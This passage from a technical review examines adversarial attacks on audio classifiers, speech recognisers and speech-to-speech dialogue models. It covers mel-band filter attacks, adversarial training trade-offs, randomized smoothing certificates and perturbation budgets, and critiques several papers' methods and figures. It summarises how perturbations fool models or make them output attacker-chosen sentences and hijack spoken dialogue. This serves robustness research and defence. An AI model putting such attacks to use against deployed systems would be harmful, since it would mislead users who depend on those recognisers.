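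The published update adds the gradients gᵢⱼ across each band, which isn't quite the gradient for the band's gain. Each filtered cell is hᵢ · xᵢⱼ, so the exact derivative for a gain is Σⱼ gᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ, which gives more weight to cells with large values. If a band has two frames, with values of 100 and 1 and gradients of −0.1 and +1, the exact derivative is −9, so lowering the gain would increase the loss. The published rule gets +0.9 and raises the gain. If the code follows the published rule, a corrected search might find more failures.

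### How much this resembles a microphone

A microphone's frequency response hardly changes during a recording, and a room's resonances are stable over a few seconds. A filter with constant gains imitates both without changing rhythm or timing, but it doesn't imitate long echoes, which spread sound into later frames. Real devices also tend to have fairly smooth responses, whereas this search can set one band to its upper limit and the next to its lower limit. Dettmer and colleagues suggest using fewer bands, or allowing only filters that match particular devices and rooms.

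The paper doesn't say whether the gains multiply the mel energies or their logarithms. If they multiply energies, each band changes by the same proportion in every frame, as with an equaliser. If they multiply logarithms, the change in each spectrogram cell depends on its level. Multiplying by 0.9 would move a cell at −60 dB by 6 dB but one at −20 dB by only 2 dB, which no microphone does. The paper's comparison with filtering a waveform suggests energies, but classifiers of this kind usually take log-mel features. Readers can't convert ε to decibels without knowing which the gains multiply.

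Audibility is also uncertain. Dettmer and colleagues published sound examples and say that the filters are hard to notice at small ε and sound more natural than added noise, but they didn't test this on listeners and recommend doing so. One reason their claim is plausible, if the gains multiply energies, is that a filter can't add noise to a silent pause, where people would notice it most.

They believe theirs is the first study of filter-based attacks, but O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) had already used gradient descent to tune a filter that fooled a network over the air. That filter changes from frame to frame, so it's less like a change of microphone.

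### A gradient search against random filters

The researchers tested PaSST, a transformer (a network that compares patches of the spectrogram with one another), and CNN14, a convolutional network. Both had already learned from AudioSet, a large collection of sounds from online videos. The researchers then trained five copies of each on each of three datasets:

- ESC-50 has 50 classes of everyday sound, such as animal noises and city sounds.
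- SpeechCommands has 35 spoken words that people recorded on phones and laptops.
- NSynth has 305,979 notes from musical instruments, and the task is to name the instrument.

Accuracy fell sharply on all three datasets, even at small ε. Training had already included random volume changes, masked parts of the spectrogram and mixtures of two clips, but these common precautions didn't prevent the drop. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't list them.

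As a control, the researchers tried random filters within the same limits. The gradient search did significantly more damage in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. The exception was CNN14 on NSynth, where either the gradient gave little help or so many filters fool the network that random sampling finds them easily. The second explanation would be more worrying for ordinary use, because people could then encounter a harmful filter by chance.

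Neither the gradient search nor the random search reliably found the most harmful filter at ε = 1, which sets every gain to 0 and erases the sound. The accuracies at ε = 1 are therefore higher than the true worst-case accuracy, and those at smaller ε may be too. A wrong answer at ε = 1 is also weak evidence of fragility, since a listener couldn't name an erased sound either.

### Training at one size and testing at another

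Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that give a low average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a low loss after the worst perturbation within the budget:

minimise over θ: average₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_δ loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

No formula gives the inner maximum, so adversarial training runs a search such as PGD on each batch of training examples. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. In experiments by Dettmer and colleagues, training took up to ten times as long on the two larger datasets.

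Dettmer and colleagues trained a separate PaSST network on each dataset for each ε from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, then tested every network over the same range. Even training at a small ε made the network much more robust than the ordinary one. Each network's accuracy began to decline once the test ε exceeded its training ε. Networks trained at a large ε did better against strong filters but lost some accuracy on unfiltered sound. The researchers call this loss slight and consider it reasonable for the networks trained at smaller ε.

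The right training budget therefore depends on the changes a classifier will encounter in use. Training at ε = 1 prepares it for filters that remove whole bands, which is unnecessary if real microphones differ much less. Training slightly above the expected limit is a reasonable precaution. The TransferBreaker experiments on Whisper did this by training at 22 dB and testing at 27 dB.

Small differences in the grid may not mean much, because there was only one network for each training ε. ESC-50, where the attacks did the most damage, is also small, with 1,200 clips for training and about 400 for testing. The researchers tested the trained networks only with the search used in training, and a different search might find filters that the training missed.

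Other researchers have reduced the computation needed for adversarial training. Hoedt and colleagues perturbed the data for their music emotion models in only one of every five passes, using up to 50 search steps. If each search step takes as much computation as a training step, this schedule still needs up to about 11 times as much as training without perturbations. A single-step search needs far less computation but gives weaker protection, as it did for the 2015 genre classifiers.

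### What robustness costs on clean sound

*Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) reports a similar trade-off for additive perturbations. Adversarial training made six networks harder to fool but less accurate on clean sound. With no limit on the perturbation, attacks could still fool the trained networks more than 90% of the time, though they might need larger perturbations than before.

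In the music emotion experiments, the average correlation between predictions and human ratings on clean music fell from 0.73 to 0.67 for one network and from 0.70 to 0.66 for the other. The mean absolute error hardly changed. The model that first predicts musical qualities also reached only 0.67, so it became robust without adversarial training but still lost some accuracy. Hoedt and colleagues' search may have made all the robust models look better than they are. Its step was twice the perturbation limit, so every step moved each value to one of its two extremes, and the search never tested values in between.

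Adversarial training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and reported no loss of clean accuracy. They set the perturbation budget by SNR, so it scales with the level of each clip. This may help preserve accuracy, because a fixed budget would let the perturbation drown out quiet training clips. They also made their classifier more robust on UrbanSound8K, a dataset of city noises, by cutting and mixing pairs of clips during adversarial training.

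### Better on clean bird recordings, still easy to fool

Adversarial training can even improve clean accuracy when the test recordings differ a lot from the training ones. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on recordings that each focus on one bird and tested them on recordings from fixed outdoor microphones, where several species often sing at once over background noise. ConvNeXt has an ordinary output layer, while AudioProtoPNet uses the same main network but classifies a sound by comparing it with learned examples called prototypes.

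During training, a single-step search could change each cell of the log-mel spectrogram by up to 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers then ran two ten-step PGD searches, one for the largest change in the network's internal representation and the other for a wrong final answer. The clean score in the table is mean average precision over seven test datasets, where higher is better. The other columns show how well performance held up under each search, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

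| Network and training | Clean score | Internal search, ε = 0.01 | Internal search, ε = 0.05 | Output search, ε = 0.01 | Output search, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| ConvNeXt, adversarial | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet, adversarial | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

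Adversarial training improved both networks on unperturbed recordings. The gain was largest on a noisy dataset with many overlapping calls, where AudioProtoPNet's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32. The networks gained almost nothing on the dataset where they already scored 0.68. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps most when the training and test recordings differ most. Across the seven datasets, the correlation between the gain and their estimate of this difference was only 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few datasets.

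It's also unclear whether the adversarial perturbations caused the improvement. The method perturbs both the network's input and its weights, and penalises any difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed sound. The ordinary networks were trained without any of these changes. A comparison with random perturbations of the same size would show whether the adversarial search was necessary.

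The robustness results are much weaker. The networks had trained with perturbations of up to 0.1, but the output search at 0.05 wiped out their performance. In the filter experiments, by contrast, networks mostly withstood perturbations up to the size used in training. One likely reason for the difference is that training used a single-step search, which is much weaker than the ten-step search in the test. Another is that the bird search could change every cell separately, while the filter search could change only 128 numbers.

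At ε = 0.05, the adversarially trained AudioProtoPNet scored 0.56 against the internal search and 0.00 against the other search. Changing the internal representation as much as possible is evidently not the most efficient way to make the answer wrong, and a tester who had used only the internal search would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

### Fourier, wavelet and cepstral inputs

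Some researchers have tried to make classifiers more robust by changing how sound is represented instead of how the classifier is trained. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* compared three kinds of input on a convolutional network, ResNet-18. A Fourier spectrogram uses windows of one length for all frequencies. A wavelet spectrogram compares the sound with stretched and compressed copies of a short wave, so it can locate high frequencies in time more precisely than low ones. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients summarise the shape of each frame's spectrum in a few numbers.

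The table gives the results on UrbanSound8K for the most accurate main setting of each input. A fooling score of 1 means an attack always worked. The last column shows the average number of gradient computations for the attack that needed the most.

| Input | Clean accuracy | Fooling scores of six attacks | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepstral coefficients | 71.25% | 0.94 to 0.995 | 2,791 |
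| Fourier spectrogram | 92.23% | 0.94 to 0.99 | 3,342 |
| Wavelet spectrogram | 94.70% | 0.92 to 0.95 | 4,684 |

The network was easy to fool whichever of the three inputs it used. The paper recommends wavelets because they gave the highest accuracy and made attacks require about 1.7 times as much computation as with cepstral coefficients. But extra computation only slows a tester who has the model and enough time. It does not show whether the perturbation had to be larger, which a robustness test should measure.

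The ranking of networks by robustness can also depend on whether it is based on an attack's success rate or on the computation the attack needs. AlexNet, an older network, had a fooling score about 12 points lower than ResNet-18's, which suggests it is more robust, but attacks on it needed about 31% fewer gradient computations, which suggests the opposite.

The paper also concludes that more accurate models are less robust. This was often true when the researchers changed the settings for one kind of input. With cepstral coefficients on a small dataset, for example, the most accurate setting was also the easiest to fool with five of the six attacks. But across the different kinds of input, the wavelet network was the most accurate and had the lowest fooling scores.

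These attacks edited spectrograms directly, and many of the edited spectrograms may not match any sound. In a brief test on networks that take waveforms as input, attacks reduced performance by about 30% on average, but multiplying the perturbed sound by a small random factor restored the correct label.

Later studies haven't settled which input is best. Both the filter experiments and the bird experiments started from mel spectrograms, and the networks still failed under small changes. Neither set of experiments included wavelet or cepstral networks for comparison. A fair test would measure perturbations the same way for every input, preferably after converting them back into sound.

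### Do transformers hold up better?

*Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection* compared four networks on AudioSet, which has 527 kinds of sound. All four took the same log-mel features, with 64 bands and 400 frames. The researchers tried adversarial perturbations with a limit of 0.1, random noise on the features, and silencing every other quarter of a second. They scored the networks by mean average precision.

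| Network | Clean | Random noise | Peak-bounded attack | Euclidean attack | Alternate quarter-seconds silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.411 | 0.248 | 0.260 | 0.263 | 0.052 |
| Convolutional with transformer | 0.411 | 0.056 | 0.164 | 0.117 | 0.033 |
| Convolutional with recurrent layers | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.082 | 0.144 | 0.067 |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 0.382 | 0.165 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

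The transformer kept the highest score under both attacks, while ResNet's score fell almost to zero. The paper concludes that transformers are more robust to noise of every kind, but the network with recurrent layers did slightly better in the last column.

The peak-bounded results are also unreliable. A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of at most 0.1 can't change any cell by more than 0.1, so it also satisfies the peak bound. A good peak-bounded search should therefore do at least as much damage as a Euclidean one. Against the convolutional network with a transformer, it did less (0.164 compared with 0.117), so it missed perturbations that were within its limit. The peak bound also allows a root-mean-square change 160 times as large, because there are 25,600 cells, yet the two attacks hurt the plain transformer about equally. Using only a single step would explain the peak-bounded attack's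 weakness. The paper describes the attack as a single step in one sentence but appears to give it 20 steps in the next.

The transformer's robustness could come from its size or its earlier training rather than its design. It has 87.9 million parameters, more than three times as many as any of the other networks, and it started from weights trained on photographs. Without those weights, its clean score was only 0.264.

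Silencing alternate quarter-seconds did more damage than either attack to every network except ResNet, although it involves no search. The remaining sound was still informative. When the researchers removed the silences and joined the remaining pieces, the transformer's score rose from 0.052 to 0.313. This shows that small additive changes don't expose every weakness of a classifier, and the filter results support the same conclusion.

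Newer results don't show that transformers are reliably more robust. The filter search badly damaged the performance of both PaSST, a transformer, and CNN14, a convolutional network. Studies of speech recognisers have ranked the robustness of designs differently, partly because some searches were weaker on some designs. A smaller design choice can matter. In the bird experiments, AudioProtoPNet gained more robustness from adversarial training than ConvNeXt did, even though only their final layers differ. But that advantage disappeared under the output search at ε = 0.05, where both networks failed completely.

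## Certified robustness and what a guarantee for audio covers

Adding random noise to a recording before recognition can drown out an adversarial perturbation, but the noise also causes errors of its own. Olivier and Raj tried this on Whisper base. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to each recording and measured the WER:

| Added noise | Clean speech | PGD at 40 dB | PGD at 35 dB |
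|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

At σ = 0.02, the noise removed more than half the errors under attack but nearly tripled the errors on clean speech. More noise made all three results worse. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, noise at σ = 0.02 has about 22 times the amplitude of a perturbation 35 dB below the speech.

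These results still cover only one search, and a better search might do more damage. For classifiers, though, randomized smoothing allows a proof that covers every possible search. It adds noise to the input many times and takes a vote among the predictions.

### From a vote to a radius

Let f be a classifier and ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every sample. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever answer f gives most often on noisy copies of the input:

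g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr(f(x + ε) = c)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if this answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below R can change it:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1 at about 0.84 and 2 at about 0.977. So if f gives the same answer on 84% of noisy copies, the certified radius is about σ.

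Adding a perturbation δ to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖, and some of them may cross into another class. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat, at right angles to δ, and σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the shift, the original answer has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof needs no assumptions about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size. Without such assumptions, no larger radius can be guaranteed.

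Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most common answer.
2. Run f on many new copies, such as 10,000, and count how often that answer appears.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on p that has at most a small probability α, such as 0.001, of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the answer and R. Otherwise, abstain.

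### A certificate compared with a failed search

If PGD finds no harmful perturbation, another attack may still find one. A certificate rules out harmful perturbations within the certified radius R, with 99.9% confidence if α is 0.001. But a perturbation just outside R isn't necessarily harmful. The smallest harmful perturbation lies somewhere between R and the size of the smallest perturbation that has fooled the same smoothed classifier.

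The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier and to the recording tested. A product that runs the base classifier f once without noise has no guarantee, and another recording of the same word needs its own certificate.

The certified answer can also be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate guarantees the model will give the same answer for all inputs within a certain distance, whether or not that answer is correct. A classifier that labels every sound "dog" would get a certificate for every recording. If someone has already perturbed a recording, the certificate may guarantee the wrong answer. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test clips that are correctly classified and certified.

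### Certificates for spoken words and everyday sounds

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026), Park, Chaudhari and colleagues certified networks on one-second Speech Commands clips in 12 classes and on five-second ESC-50 clips. The networks took waveforms as input and computed log-mel features from them. Training included Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005.

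The procedure used 100 noisy copies to choose each answer and 10,000 to certify it, with a failure level of 0.001. The certified SNR in the table is 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂/R), so a lower value means a stronger guarantee. At each σ, both datasets had the same median radius.

| σ | Median radius | Speech Commands, certified accuracy | Speech Commands, certified SNR | ESC-50, certified accuracy | ESC-50, certified SNR |
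|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.007996 | 92.25% | 83.98 dB | 68.70% | 90.97 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.015993 | 92.55% | 77.96 dB | 68.53% | 84.95 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.031986 | 92.65% | 71.94 dB | 68.17% | 78.93 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.063972 | 92.10% | 65.92 dB | 65.53% | 72.91 dB |

The accuracies count every correct clip with a radius above zero, however small.

The shared median radius comes from the number of noisy copies. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p can't exceed α^(1/n). With these settings, that is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.99931, and Φ⁻¹ of this is 3.1986. Multiplying by σ = 0.0025 gives the reported 0.007996, and the other medians are also 3.1986σ. For a typical clip, all 10,000 copies got the same answer, so the radius reached its ceiling. The true radius may be larger, but proving it takes many more copies. Using 100,000 copies would take ten times the computation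 and raise the ceiling to 3.81σ, an increase of only 1.5 dB.

The 7 dB gap between the datasets comes from clip length. Park and colleagues correctly describe it as a difference in waveform energy, but they scaled all the clips to the same RMS. A five-second clip has five times as many samples as a one-second clip, so at the same RMS its norm is √5 times as large, a difference of 7.0 dB. The gap is therefore not evidence that one network is more robust than the other.

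The certified SNR follows from the SNR of the smoothing noise and the number of samples N:

certified SNR = noise SNR + 20 log₁₀(√N / Φ⁻¹(p))

With 10,000 noisy copies, the largest perturbation that randomized smoothing can certify is 32 dB quieter than the added noise for a one-second clip at 16 kHz, and 39 dB quieter for a five-second clip.

### Waveforms, log-mel features and clipped audio

A certificate covers changes to the representation where the tester adds the noise, such as the waveform or the log-mel features. Many of the changes it covers in log-mel features match no real sound. A radius certified for the waveform has no simple conversion to one for log-mel features, because a faint sound can greatly change the logarithm of a nearly silent cell while hardly affecting a loud one.

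At σ = 0.02 on ESC-50, smoothing the log-mel features gave a certified accuracy of 68.42%, compared with 65.53% for smoothing the waveform. This comparison doesn't show which method is better, because 0.02 is an amplitude for the waveform and a change in log energy for the log-mel features. If the logarithm is natural and the features aren't rescaled, that change is less than 0.1 dB. On Speech Commands, certified accuracy was slightly lower for log-mel smoothing, at 91.59% compared with 92.10%.

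Some systems process the noisy waveform again before classifying it, for example by clipping every sample to between −1 and 1. The theorem still covers the same set of waveform changes, but the guarantee now applies to the clipper and classifier together. That is the right thing to certify if the finished product also clips its input. It isn't a certificate for the classifier alone. (The results section of the paper says that clipping changes the set of perturbations, but its own derivation shows that only the certified function changes.)

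Park and colleagues report that, at σ = 0.0025, clipping lowered certified accuracy by 12.2 points on Speech Commands, to 80.05%, and by 15 points on ESC-50, to 53.70%. Clipping also made the total change to the waveform larger than the added noise, by a factor of about 272 on Speech Commands and 231 on ESC-50.

These ratios are so large because the clips were so loud. The reported radii and SNRs imply that every clip had an RMS of about 1. Speech that loud has peaks far above 1, so clipping cuts off much of it, with or without smoothing noise. A change 272 times as large as noise with an RMS of 0.0025 has an RMS of 0.68, or about 68% of the clip's RMS. The same clipping would usually leave speech with an RMS of 0.05 unchanged.

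The researchers report that rescaling each noisy clip to its original peak changed the waveform even more, by about 351 times the noise. The published formula can't produce that result, because such faint noise hardly moves the peak. The figure would fit code that scaled every clip to a peak of 1 instead. This mismatch is a good reason to follow the researchers' own advice to report the gain and any later processing.

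### How certified levels compare with successful attacks

The certified SNRs range from about 66 to 91 dB, while PGD badly damaged undefended Whisper's transcripts at 35 to 40 dB. The strongest median certificate covers perturbations with only about 0.05% of the clip's amplitude, and the attacks on Whisper were 20 to 35 times as large. Five of the eight median certificates cover only perturbations smaller than the rounding error from storing ordinary speech as 16-bit numbers, which is about 75 dB below speech with an RMS of 0.05.

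The models and tasks are very different, since Whisper transcribes whole sentences and these networks choose from a short list. The undefended sound classifiers that Subramanian and colleagues fooled almost every time, at average SNRs of 49 to 56 dB, are a closer comparison. Park and colleagues did not attack their own networks, so we don't know how large a perturbation would fool those networks.

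Certifying a one-second clip at 40 dB would take smoothing noise at about 8 dB, and the model would still have to give the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies. A five-second clip would need noise at about 1 dB. The noise has to be this loud because of the same √N factor that makes random noise so much less harmful than an adversarial perturbation. For a ten-second sentence with an RMS of 0.05, noise at σ = 0.02 could certify a perturbation at 50 dB at best, even if the recogniser gave the same answer every time. With 10,000 copies, this method therefore could not have come close to proving Whisper's improvement at 35 and 40 dB.

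Changes that don't resemble added noise are also hard to cover. A filter that takes 1% off the amplitude of the frequencies carrying half a clip's energy makes a change at 43 dB, which is outside every median radius in the table. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) notes that existing certificates for fake-voice detectors generally can't verify robustness to synthetic speech, and suggests estimating the probability of failure instead.

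Some methods certify an ordinary network without adding noise. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) start with a range for each audio sample, then compute bounds on the resulting log-mel features and the network's outputs. If the bounds guarantee that the correct word still gets the highest score, the clip is certified with no chance of statistical error. But the bounds become looser at each step. On a small network for 35 spoken words, the method certified 75% of correctly classified clips against perturbations with a relative peak level of −110 dB, and 46% at −100 dB, which is still smaller than one step of a 16-bit recording.

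### Guarantees for transcripts

Voting on whole transcripts doesn't work well. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produced 100 different transcripts. They instead used ROVER, which lines up the transcripts, in their case from 16 copies, and picks the most common word at each position.

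The recogniser also has to work on noisy input. Adding noise at σ = 0.02 to DeepSpeech2's input without retraining the model raised its WER on clean speech from 8% to 72%. Under PGD at 35 dB, its WER was 79% with the noise and 63% with no defence. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on noisy speech and added voting, its WER fell to 14% on clean speech and 34% under attack. An attacker then needed a perturbation at 8 dB, instead of 27 dB, to make it output a chosen sentence or something close to it.

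Averaging the gradient over 16 noisy copies strengthened the attack search, raising the defended model's WER at 35 dB from 29% to 34%. The results above include this stronger search.

Olivier and Raj also derived a guarantee by turning transcription into a yes-or-no question. They fixed a reference sentence s and an error limit k, and asked whether each noisy transcript has a WER below k against s. If the answer is yes with probability p above one half, then under any perturbation with a norm below σΦ⁻¹(p), more than half of the noisy transcripts will still be within the limit.

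If 84% of noisy transcripts have a WER below 20% against the reference sentence s, the certified radius is about σ, the standard deviation of the added noise. For a ten-second clip with an RMS of 0.05 and σ = 0.02, a perturbation of that size is 60 dB below the signal. Because s is the model's own voted transcript, the guarantee doesn't show that the words are correct. It also applies to individual noisy transcripts, not to the finished system's output, which is a vote over 16 of them.

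They never computed this guarantee for any sentence, because each one would have taken tens of thousands of runs. They measured all the word error rates they report against particular attacks.

### Guarantees for speech-to-speech models

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) applies smoothing to a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The method adds noise to the internal representation that an audio codec computes from the user's speech, with stronger noise in directions where the representation naturally varies more.

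The certified version of the method runs the model on 1,000 noisy copies and uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort each spoken response into one of nine categories. The most common category is guaranteed not to change if the codec's representation moves by less than the certified radius, but the wording of the response can still change within a category. With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 copies, the radius can't exceed 0.616, and the method certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5.

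Converting that radius into a change in the sound requires a limit on how much the codec can magnify a perturbation. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated this limit from recordings, using the 95th percentile, so it isn't proven. With this estimate, the certificate covers perturbations up to about 26 dB below the masking threshold. It therefore covers none of their attacks, which ranged from 20 dB below the threshold up to the threshold itself.

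The paper's main result, a fall in successful hijacking from 91.7% to 8.3%, comes from the deployed version of the model, which has no certificate because it trains with noise but runs without it. The certificate, described in the abstract as "a guaranteed floor that the empirical robustness far exceeds", applies to a different version. A stronger search could still hijack the deployed version more often.

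## Typical perturbation budgets compared

Audio has no standard perturbation budget, but most waveform tests on speech recognisers allow an SNR between 20 and 40 dB, so the perturbation has 10% to 1% of the speech's amplitude. Peak bounds are mostly between 0.001 and 0.02 on the ±1 scale. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, a perturbation that stayed at the bound throughout would have an SNR of 34 dB at 0.001 and 8 dB at 0.02. Perturbations limited by a masking threshold often have a lower SNR, roughly 4 to 22 dB where reported. Sound classifiers can fail with much quieter perturbations, at an SNR of around 50 dB.

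The table compares the main tests. "No conversion" marks budgets that have no fixed equivalent in decibels of SNR.

| Test | Where the change goes | Budget as stated | SNR | Evidence on audibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, sound classifiers | Waveform | Median certified radius of 0.008 to 0.064 | 66 to 91 dB | None | Correct answer certified for 66% to 93% of clips |
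| Olivier and Raj, Whisper large | Waveform | Minimum SNR | 35 dB | Rule of thumb | WER rose from 1.6% to 45.3% |
| Nafez and colleagues, fine-tuned recognisers | Waveform | Peak bound set from a minimum SNR | 27 dB or more | Computed quality scores | Average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6% |
| Kereliuk and colleagues, genre classifier (GTZAN) | Spectrogram, converted to sound at each step | Minimum SNR of 15 dB | 23 dB on average | The researchers' own listening | Accuracy fell from 49% to chance |
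| Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech | Waveform | None fixed; mean relative peak level of −31 dB | About 20 dB | Noise heard in 66% of clips, in a later test on another recogniser | Every chosen sentence produced |
| Schönherr and colleagues, Kaldi | Time-frequency coefficients | Masking threshold with no tolerance | 19 dB | Listeners usually preferred the original | At least 91% of commands produced |
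| Qin and colleagues, Lingvo | Waveform | Penalty above the masking threshold | Not derivable | Noise heard in 23% of clips, and in 19% of clean ones | Every chosen sentence produced |
| Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, SpeechBrain | Waveform | Masking penalty, with simulated rooms | 3.6 dB | 6% of clips rated clean, against 82% of originals | 76.5% of searches succeeded, but no full sentence in a real office |
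| Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, direct denoiser | Spectrogram | Euclidean bound of 10, masking tolerance of 20 dB | 12.9 dB | Computed quality score | Chosen sentence produced with a WER of 20% |
| *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* | Waveform, limited through its spectrogram | Masking thresholds lowered by 12 dB | Not derivable | ABX score of 59%, with thresholds lowered by 16 dB | All four denoisers could be made to output gibberish, though exploding gradients partly protected Full-SubNet+ |
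| Dettmer and colleagues, sound classifiers | Mel bands | Gains between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | No conversion | The researchers' own listening | Accuracy fell sharply even at small ε |
| Heinrich and colleagues, bird classifiers | Log-mel cells | Change of at most 0.05 | No conversion | No sound to play | All four networks failed completely |

Even when a filter budget can be converted to SNR, the result can mislead. If the filter gains multiply energies, a budget of ε = 0.1 keeps the SNR at about 26 dB or higher. White noise at 26 dB can be clearly audible in a pause, but this filter changes no band by more than half a decibel. Dettmer and colleagues suggest limiting future filter attacks by SNR, as noise tests do. Both kinds of test would then use the same measure, but a listener could still find one perturbation far more noticeable than the other at the same SNR.

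### Budgets in recent work

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, used a limit of 20 dB to test perturbations that must be ready before the speaker says the targeted words. A language model predicts how a sentence will continue, and a second network uses the prediction to generate a perturbation for the next three seconds. The method raised wav2vec 2.0's WER from 2.05% to as much as 35.63%. White noise at the same level kept the WER within 0.2% of the clean figure, so the increase came from the perturbation's shape rather than its loudness.

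If a perturbation covers three seconds of an evenly loud ten-second clip, an SNR of 20 dB over those three seconds corresponds to about 25 dB over the whole clip. Papers that state the same SNR can therefore allow different amounts of perturbation energy.

Xie and colleagues call a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB realistic but ran no listening test. They chose SNR because norms correlate poorly with what people hear. But an SNR limit is a scaled Euclidean norm limit, so it has much the same weaknesses.

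The results don't show the worst case at 20 dB. Ordinary PGD, with access to the complete recording, reached a WER of only 17.01%, while the new method reached 35.63%. Both had the same SNR limit, so a strong enough search should have done at least as well as the new method.

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues used levels from 0 to 40 dB in steps of 10, also without a listening test. Testing across a range doesn't require any one level to be inaudible.

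The budgets in a third study are far larger. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, attacked models that answer questions about videos by changing only the soundtrack. They optimised one ten-second perturbation over many clips, with peak limits from 0.3 to 1.0, at least 15 times the largest usual bound for speech. They then rescaled each perturbed soundtrack to a peak of about 1. Plain SNR would count that change of volume as noise, so they reported scale-invariant SNR, which separates the perturbed clip x̂ into a scaled copy of the original, s, and a remainder, e:

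s = (⟨x̂, x⟩ / ‖x‖²) · x, e = x̂ − s, SI-SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖s‖ / ‖e‖)

At 0 dB, the remainder has as much energy as the scaled original. Average values ranged from −11.48 to +0.56 dB, depending on what the search was designed to disrupt. The most successful perturbation changed 96.03% of correct answers on one benchmark. Its value was −6.23 dB, which means the remainder had about four times the energy of the scaled original.

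The paper describes some of these attacks as having low perceptual distortion. It bases this on LPIPS, a similarity score from a network trained on pictures, applied here to spectrograms. There was no listening test, and an added sound about as strong as the original soundtrack would be easy to hear.

Loudness doesn't explain all the failures. The loudest perturbation, at −11.48 dB, changed only 10.27% of correct answers on the same benchmark. In Hussain and colleagues' tests, a perturbation at −1.77 dB raised Whisper's WER by 96 percentage points, while one at −1.02 dB, almost the same level, raised it by 10. These results seem to contradict their conclusion that speech recognisers respond mainly to the size of the distortion.

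### Levels chosen by ear and levels chosen by habit

Few researchers let listeners influence the budget. One exception is the denoiser study, which lowered its masking thresholds after people had listened to earlier masked perturbations. Qin and colleagues, Schönherr and colleagues, and Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi ran listening tests on their finished perturbations. Most of the other levels in the table are based on convention, computed scores or the researchers' own listening.

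The convention has some support for easier tasks. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* cites user studies in which people did not notice norm-limited perturbations used against speaker verification or in simple attacks on speech recognisers. But making a recogniser output a whole chosen sentence usually takes a louder perturbation, and a tester can't assume that it will be inaudible because quieter ones were.

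### When SNR fails for resynthesised speech

SNR compares two waveforms sample by sample and counts every difference as noise. The attack by Liao and colleagues edits a speech model's internal features and uses a neural network to generate a new waveform from them. SNR is unsuitable for this attack because the new waveform need not line up with the original.

A short delay inflates this difference, as it does squared error in denoiser tests. A steady tone delayed by a sixth of a cycle sounds the same but has an SNR of 0 dB. Its scale-invariant SNR is −4.8 dB, because that measure corrects for volume but not timing.

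Liao and colleagues report no SNR and say that it is not meaningful to match norms exactly across added noise, a short sound placed before the speech, and resynthesis. They limited the change in features to 10% of the original features' norm. A waveform perturbation with 10% of the signal's norm would give an SNR of 20 dB, but the size of a change in features has no fixed relation to the size of the change in sound.

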